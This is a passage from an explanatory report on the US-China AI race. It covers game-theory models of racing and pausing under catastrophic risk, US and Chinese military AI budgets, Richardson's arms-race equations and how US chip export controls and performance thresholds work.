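The percentages don't carry over to the United States and China, whose governments care about military power and their citizens' lives as well as profits. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models two countries and finds that mutual restraint benefits both. But compute keeps growing during a pause, so with each year a country that cheats could move ahead faster. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring over time, and this can become too expensive before the weaker country has caught up.

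### Why a worse disaster might not stop the race

Many people expect that a large enough danger would frighten rivals into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. Two countries compete to deploy AGI, at a cost of I to whichever deploys it. With probability π it works as intended, and the leader receives a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each country D. If the winner takes everything, the two can expect:

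- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π. Suppose AGI works with probability 0.8, deployment costs 10 and disaster costs 500. Each country then wants to be first if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But once the risk of disaster is included, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is above 137.5. Between those two values, both countries race to deploy even though each expects deployment to make it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the disaster costs 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays the same, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

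Nuclear deterrence works differently because both countries survive if neither strikes, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first.

Tan's result depends on comparing first place with second place. Someone deploys in either case, so the harm from a disaster cancels out, as it does in the stag hunt above. If the rival is certain to race, racing is better by 8 points (−18 against −26), and it would still be better by 8 if disaster were ten times as bad. If the rival would hold back, the disaster counts in full. Tan's model therefore describes a country that has already concluded its rival won't stop. Tan accepts this, and says that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while this model starts with the race under way. The model doesn't show that two countries still able to make an agreement would refuse one.

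Tan also shows how good intentions can speed up a race. Suppose one country thinks its AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. If a disaster means a loss of 500, the country values the 5-point reduction in risk from getting there first at 25. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would race even if the prize were worth nothing. If both countries believe they are the more careful one, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

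Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system forfeit money posted in advance, ideally twice the damage a disaster would do to each country. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much and that no authority could collect it from Washington or Beijing. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48% of it for the leader to wait as long as the two countries' joint interest requires. Tan argues that monitoring helps while both countries are far from AGI, but that near the end it could reveal to one of them that it is about to lose and set off a last sprint.

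### When rivals can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that greater danger can stop a race. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily on its own, but more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that ends all their profits.

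At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that look only at the current state of the race. At high risk, the companies can keep pace with safety in equilibrium, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. This is because each company profits from its own progress but loses from its rival's. If both slow down, each gives up only the difference between that profit and that loss, but a company that slows down alone gives up all the profit and still suffers the loss. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to make it race.

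Danger matters in this model because slowing down can reduce it. The risk at each moment depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses gains some safe time even if its rival later catches up. In Tan's model, by contrast, a country that waits does not reduce the danger.

Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder. A company may use a new model internally for months before outsiders know about it. If the delay is six months and safe development moves at half of full speed, a company that secretly races gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. Cooperation survives any delay when risk is high, can survive only a short enough delay when risk is intermediate, and fails even without a delay when risk is low. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend that companies let outside evaluators see their unreleased models. They think their results might also apply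 to the United States and China, though they modeled profit-seeking companies.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous, because the two models allow different choices. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can slow down together and speed up again if one of them cheats. Revealing whether Washington or Beijing is ahead could therefore make the race worse if they have no agreement to slow down, but could help sustain an agreement if they have one.

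### A pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each country's own interests. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, a country either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A country that pauses is less likely to win, but still can. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a disaster to be worse than losing.

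The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for a winner-takes-all race between two equally matched countries, with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race. Above that ratio, a joint pause is stable, provided each country trusts the other. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other were racing. A country that paused alone would reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but the overall risk of disaster would fall from 15% to about 12%, because the careful country might still win.

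Both thresholds are lower when the winner's advantage is smaller. They also fall when there is more uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling that uncertainty lowers them to roughly 0.8 and 2.2.

A large lead can create a different problem, in which the leading country feels safe enough from being overtaken to pause, while the lagging country sees its only chance and races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and opponents of an American pause fear something similar. It also requires the lagging country to think that losing control of AI would not be too harmful, so persuading Beijing of the danger would help as much as staying ahead of China.

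They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, but most of their evidence comes from open letters, American opinion polls and the safety summits that began in Britain in 2023. This is weak evidence about China. The November 2026 essay in *Qiushi* is more relevant, though it didn't call for a slowdown.

### Three assumptions behind the disagreement

**How likely disaster is.** In most of these models, a 1% risk of disaster leads to a race that is unlikely to stop without outside pressure. At 20%, several of them allow cooperation. Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, and the two estimates may differ. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing at 5%, with the payoffs in the first table. Washington would keep a joint pause, but Beijing would gain by breaking it. Knowing this, Washington would race too. An agreement that relies on trust alone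 can therefore fail because one government doubts the danger. This makes shared evidence about the danger unusually valuable, perhaps more so than a promise from either side.

**All the numerical models above assume that the loser shares the disaster.** This is reasonable for a superintelligence that nobody can control, but less so for an AI accident that damages only the country where it happens. If the damage stayed with the leader, it would no longer cancel out of Tan's comparison, and the follower could wait and learn from the leader's mistakes. Chinese companies that plan to follow quickly and borrow American safety methods are counting on something like this. Their plan would be sensible for ordinary accidents but poor for loss of control, which could harm them too.

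**Whether safety slows progress.** If precautions had no downside, every developer would take them, even in a race. Some safety work also improves the product. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them better behaved and easier to sell. Months of testing before a release are harder to justify when a company is in a hurry. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, raising μ to 10, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, reduces the risk for two fully informed enemies from 67% to about 10%.

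A government could therefore lower the risk without trusting its rival, by funding safety methods that make precautions cheaper or more effective and letting both countries use them. Some of the benefit would be lost because companies race faster when racing is safer. In Gan's calculations, this cancels between 26 and 34% of the improvement.

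## Military spending on AI in the two countries

In game-theory models of the AI race, each side chooses how hard to race. Military budgets give outsiders some indirect evidence of that choice. The Trump administration asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The total for 2026 was $1.01 trillion, according to the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. Officials wrote in the book that they wanted part of the money "to win the AI arms race". China publishes a total for its defence budget but no figure for AI.

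### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first with a separate section for autonomous systems. The section totaled $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones, as DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reported. The total also included $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems, $210 million for ground vehicles and $1.2 billion for software to help all these machines work together. Only about $200 million was labeled "AI and automation", according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

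The 2027 request is about ten times as large, although it covers more kinds of spending.

| Fiscal 2027 request | Total, $ billion | Part that depends on a one-off bill, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal (data centres and chips) | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Other AI and command systems | 12.5 | up to 2.9 |
| Drones and other autonomous systems | 54.0 | 39.2 |
| Defences against drones | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| Total | 133.1 | 99.6 to 102.5 |

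The AI Arsenal would give the military and the intelligence agencies their own supercomputers in hardened data centres, with rented commercial capacity for busy periods. The Pentagon now buys chips in scattered clusters, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls inefficient. The Pentagon also wants regional computing centres near its main commands, and computers in shipping containers that can be sent to the front.

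The other AI money includes $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing equipment and office work, and $2.2 billion for research. Another $2.3 billion would go to two systems that help commanders direct attacks. One, the Maven Smart System, combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to help officers find targets.

Most of the drone money is in a programme called Drone Dominance. Its $53.6 billion includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and $14.4 billion to defend against them, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. Another $13.5 billion is for supplying troops under attack, $4.3 billion is for staff and support systems, and only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the technology that lets drones work as a group.

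Drones and defences against them make up 56% of the $133.1 billion, and computing 35%. None of the main budget lines is for building a frontier model. The Pentagon mostly gets such models from companies and offers them to its whole workforce through a platform called GenAI.mil. The AI Arsenal could change this, since the plans include a "strategic training core" and the same chips can train or run a model.

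### How much of it Congress has approved

At least three-quarters of the $133.1 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Without that bill, the request for autonomous systems would fall from $54.0 billion to $14.8 billion, not much more than the Pentagon requested a year earlier.

Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, defended this approach in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). He said reconciliation money gives the Pentagon more choice about when to spend it, which suits a one-time increase and fast-changing technology. The Senate Appropriations Committee disagrees, arguing in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that companies won't build factories without steady orders. It also notes that almost a year after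 Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation act, the Pentagon had committed only half of its share.

The committee's own plan is much smaller and would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon's main drone office, according to the summary *Defense, 2027*. In late October, Congress still had to fund the department and consider reconciliation, Daniels (2026) noted in *FY 2027 Defense Funding*. The Senate's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November. The military may therefore get only a fraction of the $133.1 billion the administration wants.

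The $13.4 billion request for 2026 has no simple approved total to compare it with, because Congress votes on individual budget lines and the Pentagon had spread the money over 348 of them (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

### The offices and the contracts

The Pentagon merged several of its data and AI offices in 2022 to create the Chief Digital and AI Office. In mid-2025 the office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. (Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.) The four contracts total at most $800 million, less than about 3% of planned spending on the AI Arsenal. The Pentagon has a larger contract with Palantir for its Maven software, and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025.

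In August 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said it would help to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator reportedly delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline.

The Trump administration folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Breaking Defense reports that DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, more than 240 times as much. All but $1 billion of the request would come from budget reconciliation. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says the increase appears to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

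In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, set deadlines in a November 30 memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, and the command is to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command needs new legislation, but if Congress doesn't act, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate existing powers.

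Secretary Hegseth wants to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions, and in October he asked for about $50 billion in reconciliation money to do it. Oliverio describes the $50 billion as separate from the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, but both are reconciliation money, so adding them together would probably count much of it twice.

### China's budget and "intelligentized" warfare

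China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $246 billion. Outside estimates are higher because the official figure leaves out some military costs, such as part of the spending on research and on the paramilitary police. For 2024, when the official budget was about $230 billion, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated $314 billion and the Pentagon estimated $330 to $450 billion. A dollar also buys more in China than in the United States, because salaries are lower and many goods are cheaper.

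Chinese strategists divide military modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives an army vehicles, ships and aircraft, and "informatization" connects them through computers and networks. In the third stage, "intelligentized" warfare, AI helps to interpret sensor data, recommend decisions and control unmanned weapons, so that an army can decide and act faster than its enemy. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards this third stage. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) calls AI central to China's preparation for it.

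Researchers study what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is buying by reading the notices it publishes for suppliers. Most of this work comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

CSET collected more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, and studied 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. About 1.9% of the public contracts from April to November involved AI or autonomy. From this, CSET estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. This minimum estimate is now six years old.

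CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It found 1,560 winning organizations and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutes with long-standing defence ties. But companies outside that traditional group won at least 764 contracts, more than a quarter of the sample, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*.

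A February 2026 study covered thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. According to CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"*, the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of war. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reported that the study found projects for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. Some requests concerned drone swarms and tools for making deepfakes.

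These studies are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weaker evidence of what it has. A request for proposals may not lead to a contract, and a contract award doesn't prove that the product works. The PLA also keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices. CSET's samples average about 43 contracts a month in 2020 and 119 a month in 2023 and 2024, but the earlier study covered only equipment, so the real growth could be much smaller.

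Datenna, a company that sells data on China, examined procurement records and found no significant fall in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked buyers acquired after the US export controls of 2022. CSET has since used its own research to argue for restrictions, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026).

### Why neither country has a reliable AI total

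Secrecy is the obvious problem, and not only in China. The 2027 American request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", with all details classified.

Military spending on AI is also hard to measure because the same purchase can serve civilian and military purposes. If the PLA uses a language model that Alibaba built for its customers, most of the cost never appears in a military budget. China encourages such sharing through a policy called military-civil fusion. The Pentagon benefits in the same way when it pays for access to a model that cost its developer billions. The contract price understates what the military gets, but counting the model's whole development cost would greatly overstate what the government spends.

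Inconsistent definitions make military AI spending as hard to measure as secrecy does. The Pentagon's $58.5 billion for AI includes networks for passing data between the armed services, which it would want even without AI. The budget book lists the AI Arsenal as a multi-year investment of $46.0 billion, but DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* lists $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure" in the procurement budget. These figures may all be correct, because they seem to cover different periods or accounts.

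Sources disagree about what the drone money covers. Breaking Defense describes DAWG's $54.6 billion as research and development, while a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion from reconciliation also covers procurement, operations, training and maintenance. A remotely piloted drone counts toward the "autonomous and remotely operated" total even if it uses no AI.

The United States probably spends more on military AI than China, given its larger budget and its companies' lead, but the public record doesn't show how much more. Dividing the American request by CSET's $1.6 billion gives a ratio of 80 to one, but that compares the most the Pentagon hopes to get in 2027, including ordinary drones, with the least the PLA was likely to have spent in 2020.

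### Private money is much larger

Chan said four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which is 11 times the Pentagon's AI request for 2027. If Congress rejects the AI Arsenal, that sum will be more than 50 times the rest of the request. Not all of the companies' spending is for AI, but most of the growth in it is.

Chinese companies spend less on AI than American companies do, but they too probably outspend their country's military. In February 2025 Alibaba announced plans to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year.

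Military spending is therefore a poor guide to who will build the strongest models. It has more effect on how quickly soldiers get those models, and on whether they have the drones, secure networks and training to use them. The imbalance between commercial and military spending also makes the security dilemma worse, because a Chinese planner assessing what the American military could do with AI has to look at commercial data centres too, and can't tell which of them the Pentagon might use in a war.

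### Richardson's arms race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wanted to know why some rivals keep arming while others settle down. Richardson's answer was a pair of equations. If x is one country's yearly military spending and y is its rival's, then:

- change in x = ky − ax + g
- change in y = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, while a and b measure how much the burden of its own spending holds it back. The terms g and h, which Richardson called grievances, cover everything else that pushes a country to arm, such as ambition and domestic politics. They can be negative if a country is friendly toward its rival.

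If one country permanently raises its spending by a dollar, the rival eventually responds with l/b dollars, and the first country responds to that with k/a times as much. The first country therefore adds another kl/ab dollars to its original increase. The race is stable when ab is greater than kl, because each round of increases is smaller than the last and spending levels off. If ab is less than kl, each round is larger and spending grows without limit.

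Suppose two identical countries each spend $20 billion a year on military AI, with a and b at 0.5 and g and h at $10 billion. If each reacts weakly to the other's spending (k and l of 0.3), its own spending rises by 0.3 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 + 10 = $6 billion in the first year. If each reacts strongly (k and l of 0.6), its spending rises by $12 billion.

| Year | Each country's spending with weak reactions, $ billion | With strong reactions, $ billion |
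|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 26 | 32 |
| 2 | 31 | 45 |
| 5 | 40 | 93 |
| 10 | 47 | 211 |
| Long run | 50 | No limit |

When one country spends an extra dollar, the other's response leads the first to spend a further 36 cents in the stable case and $1.44 in the unstable case. Both cases have the same starting point and grievances.

One country can stop the spiral alone by reacting weakly to the other's spending. If only one country reacts strongly, each extra dollar a country spends prompts a response from its rival that leads it to spend another 72 cents. Each round of increases is therefore smaller than the last, and spending levels off. But the country that reacts strongly ends up spending $157 billion and the other $114 billion, compared with $50 billion each if both reacted weakly.

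A purely domestic political change in one country can also start an arms race. In the stable example, suppose an election raises one country's g from $10 billion to $20 billion. Its spending eventually rises from $50 billion to $81 billion, and its rival's rises from $50 billion to $69 billion, although the rival's own politics have not changed.

Richardson tested the equations on military spending in the years before the First World War. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and each yearly increase was larger than the last. The equations fit these figures very well, but four yearly increases are weak evidence. Researchers who later studied American and Soviet budgets often found that a country's spending in one year predicted its next budget better than its rival's spending did.

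The equations also leave out strategy. Richardson said they described what people would do if they did not stop to think, but governments can anticipate a rival's response, negotiate, or decide that one kind of weapon matters more than total spending.

### Reaction to each other, or politics at home?

The two countries' plans are the strongest evidence that they are reacting to each other. The Pentagon openly presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in numbers, and deterring China is one of its four main priorities. Chinese strategists developed their ideas about intelligentized warfare partly by studying American plans for military AI.

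The size and timing of the American increase seem to owe more to domestic politics. On January 7, 2026, Trump announced the $1.5 trillion target, which includes some defence spending outside the Pentagon. In his statement, reprinted in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), he justified the sum by citing "troubled and dangerous times" and didn't mention China. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said Trump "thought of the highest number he could fathom and then tweeted it", according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. Coons opposes the request, but the timing is consistent with his claim, since the Pentagon didn't release its detailed plans until months after Trump had named the total.

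Other wars have also driven spending on drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth cited a lesson from Ukraine when he announced the new command. American forces had also faced drones in the Middle East, and China's military has watched the same wars. If both countries buy more drones because of what happened in Ukraine, their budgets will rise together, which will look like an arms race even if neither is responding to the other.

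China's official military budget grew by between 6.8% and 7.2% every year from 2021 to 2025, which looks more like a long-term plan than a series of responses to the US. This is only weak evidence that China isn't reacting, because it could move money into AI without changing the total, or spend it outside the official budget.

Nobody can yet estimate the six unknowns in Richardson's equations for military AI, because the United States has published separate autonomy requests for only two years and China has published none. The evidence suggests that rivalry with China helps the Pentagon justify buying more AI, but that Trump's politics and the war in Ukraine better explain why the request jumped in 2026. If Congress approves most of the money, China's response will be a better test of whether the spending has become an arms race. That response may not be visible in China's official spending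 total, so the number and size of the PLA's AI contracts are also worth tracking.

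## How the chip export controls work

The United States limits how much compute Chinese companies and the PLA can buy. It can do this because advanced AI chips depend on only a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands. The US government can order American companies to refuse a sale, and it can use law and diplomacy to make the others refuse too.

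### The supply chain and where it can be cut

A chip begins as a design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia use specialised software to arrange tens of billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Most of this software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and a division of Siemens. In 2025 the US government required licences to sell it to China, but dropped the requirement after a few weeks as part of a trade truce.

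A factory then prints the design onto a disc of silicon by lithography, which projects the pattern with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC relies on older machines that use 193-nanometre light. It can still make advanced chips by printing one layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Since September 2023, the Netherlands has also required export licences for the best of these older machines.

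Fabrication takes hundreds of other steps, in which machines lay down thin films, etch parts of them away and check for defects. Many of these machines come from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, or from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under its own export controls in July 2023. Refusing to sell machines limits what China can make at home. Washington also restricts which customers foreign factories such as TSMC's may serve, to limit what Chinese designers can order abroad.

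A processor can only calculate as fast as data reaches it, so AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Without HBM, a Chinese factory that can produce a good processor still can't build a good AI chip.

The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into one product. TSMC does much of this itself, and specialist companies do the rest. A packager can see how many pieces of silicon go into the product and whether HBM is attached, so it is well placed to spot an AI chip disguised as something else.

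### Licences, the Entity List and foreign-made goods

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It keeps a list of sensitive products, and an exporter needs a licence to send them to certain countries or buyers. BIS may judge applications case by case, or it may apply a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses unless the applicant gives a very good reason. The choice of policy can matter as much as the list, because BIS can approve most sales of a product that is still listed.

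BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. A supplier usually needs a licence to sell them any product under American jurisdiction. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, which made it harder to avoid them by using a new subsidiary. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" in November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China suspended new controls on rare earths in exchange. BIS set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, unless it granted an extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

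The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. Without it, the controls would have little effect, because Nvidia's best chips are made mainly in Taiwan. The rule covers a product if certain American technology or software was used directly to make it, or if it came from a factory whose main equipment depends on such technology. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need the US government's permission. TSMC complies because it would struggle to operate without American equipment and software.

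The exact scope of the controls varies with the buyer. In October 2023, BIS put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List and marked them "footnote 4". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that this meant foreign factories needed a licence before sending them chips.

### The performance formula, worked for three chips

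BIS needs a way to decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely. It uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. An H100, the Nvidia chip behind many of the frontier models of 2023 and 2024, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of about 15,830, so multiplying by bit length stops a designer from lowering the score just by quoting a different kind of arithmetic. (Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half of a model's numbers because they are zero. BIS doesn't count this.)

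A limit on TPP alone would be easy to evade. A chipmaker could divide the H100 design into four smaller chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, below the limit of 4,800, and sell customers four times as many. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The smaller chips would have the same density as the H100, 19.4, and would fail this test.

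Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the strictest control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 4,992 and 6.0, so the line runs just below it. A weaker control, under which a seller may only need to notify BIS in advance, covers two further groups:

- chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92
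- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, trillions | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Result under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | Strictest control |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | No control |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 | Strictest control |

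Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points below the threshold for the first of the weaker tests, and its performance density is just below the threshold for the second.

The table also shows that the formula leaves out memory bandwidth. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but 19% more memory bandwidth. Training a model depends mostly on arithmetic, so the H20 is poor at training. But generating an answer requires repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory, which the H20 does well. Reasoning models have widened this gap in the controls because they generate much more text per answer. The formula also gives the H200 the same score as the H100, although the H200's memory is 43% faster.

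### The rules from 2022 to January 2025

BIS issued the first sweeping rule on October 7, 2022. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), it aimed to limit China's ability to develop and produce certain chips and chipmaking equipment. The rule barred unlicensed sales of the best AI chips, of products for Chinese supercomputers and of equipment for China's advanced factories. It also barred Americans from helping those factories without permission. But the chip control covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 for computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all the computing power of the originals. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model on which it based R1.

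In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added the density test, which ended sales of both chips. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they were. A second rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tightened the limits on equipment and covered some older ASML machines that contain American parts. Chips below the new thresholds remained legal, and Nvidia introduced one, the H20.

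The rules of December 2, 2024 targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. BIS controlled HBM for the first time and restricted more chipmaking equipment. It also extended its authority to more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The same day, it added 140 organisations to the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). The rules can also cover South Korean memory, according to Morrison Foerster's *Biden Administration Export Controls Restrict China Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). But the HBM control exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep shipping the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM.

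In autumn 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. BIS responded to this weakness in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires chip factories and packagers to assume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip until a trusted party shows otherwise.

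### The diffusion rule and the reversals under Trump

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, and its most ambitious, was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on January 15, 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen allies would have been able to buy them almost freely, while most other countries would have faced limits on how much compute they could import. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

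Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which chip companies and several friendly governments had protested against. The decision removed the worldwide limits, but it left exporters unsure which older requirements survived, since the diffusion rule had moved some of them to new places in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took a year to settle one important case, confirming on May 31, 2026 that exporters still needed a licence to supply chips to companies with a Chinese parent, even in a country such as Malaysia. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explained that data centres that had received chips without the right licence could keep using them until further notice.

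The government reversed its policy on the H20 faster. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The H20 was still within the formula's limits, so officials imposed the requirement by letter and defined it by the chip's memory and connection speeds. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The control had blocked sales for about three months without any change to the published thresholds.

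Trump went further in December 2025 and decided to allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now judges applications case by case instead of presuming denial. This policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8 terabytes a second.

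The Federal Register lists the conditions for these sales. The seller must show that American customers will not face shortages or delays, and that the order will not divert factory capacity from chips for the United States. Shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American users, so if Americans have received 600,000 H200s, China and Macau together can receive up to 300,000. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. Because the chips enter the country for testing, the government can charge a 25% import tariff on them. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the chips must pass through the United States.

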